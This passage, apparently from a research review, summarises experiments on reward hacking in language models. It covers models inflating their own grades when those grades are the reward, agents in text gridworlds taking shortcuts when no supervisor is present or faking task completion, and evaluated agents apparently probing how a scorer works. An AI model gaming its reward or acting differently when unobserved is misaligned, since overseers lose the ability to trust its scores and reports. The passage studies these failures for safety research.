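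Africa and Ting tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade of itself was the reward.

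On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the honest condition. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the excess, and the rest is overconfidence that the models also showed in the honest condition. On film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the excess in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

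The low quality of the summaries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward in the selfgrade condition did not depend on the summary, so training did not favor better ones. The experiment also does not show that either model understood the scoring, because the algorithm reinforces whatever came before a high reward, and a high grade always brings one. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do both.

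Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation in these small models. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that has learned that its grades affect people's trust or its own deployment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scorer worked, though these agents did not have a separate reward model and planner.

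### Language models in the safety gridworlds

A checking program removes the reward model's errors but not the gap between $R$ and $R^*$. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied this gap by turning a 2017 set of safety gridworlds into text. Each task discussed here has an observed reward, corresponding to $R$, and a hidden score for the intended behaviour, corresponding to $R^*$.

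They first tested four models without further training. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut lowers observed reward only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward.

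A model that misunderstands a task can produce these same gaps, so they do not prove that the models were pursuing reward. In Boat Race, the aim is to complete laps, but stepping back and forth over one arrow also earns reward. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without being told. Misunderstanding a task can also produce a good score. In a task about accepting interruption, the Thinking model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

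The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both measures, with no comparable gap. Afterwards, the larger models had these approximate scores:

| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
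| Absent Supervisor, 14B | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |

The 14B runs on these two tasks stopped before training had converged. Çağatan and Zhao also tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its history and rewarding varied output, but none of these changes prevented the exploits. They conclude that the models settle on an easy source of reward before they discover the safe behaviour.

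Their results suggest that insufficient exploration is only part of the problem. In Boat Race, the Thinking model completed laps and earned 24.1 in observed reward, while the trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth. A trained model that discovered laps would have gained very little by switching. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward whenever the supervisor is away, so an agent that explored everything and optimized $R$ perfectly would still take it.

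MCVL's veto worked on Absent Supervisor, but it needs a cleanly trained reward model. An agent trained with GRPO doesn't have one, so developers would have to add it.
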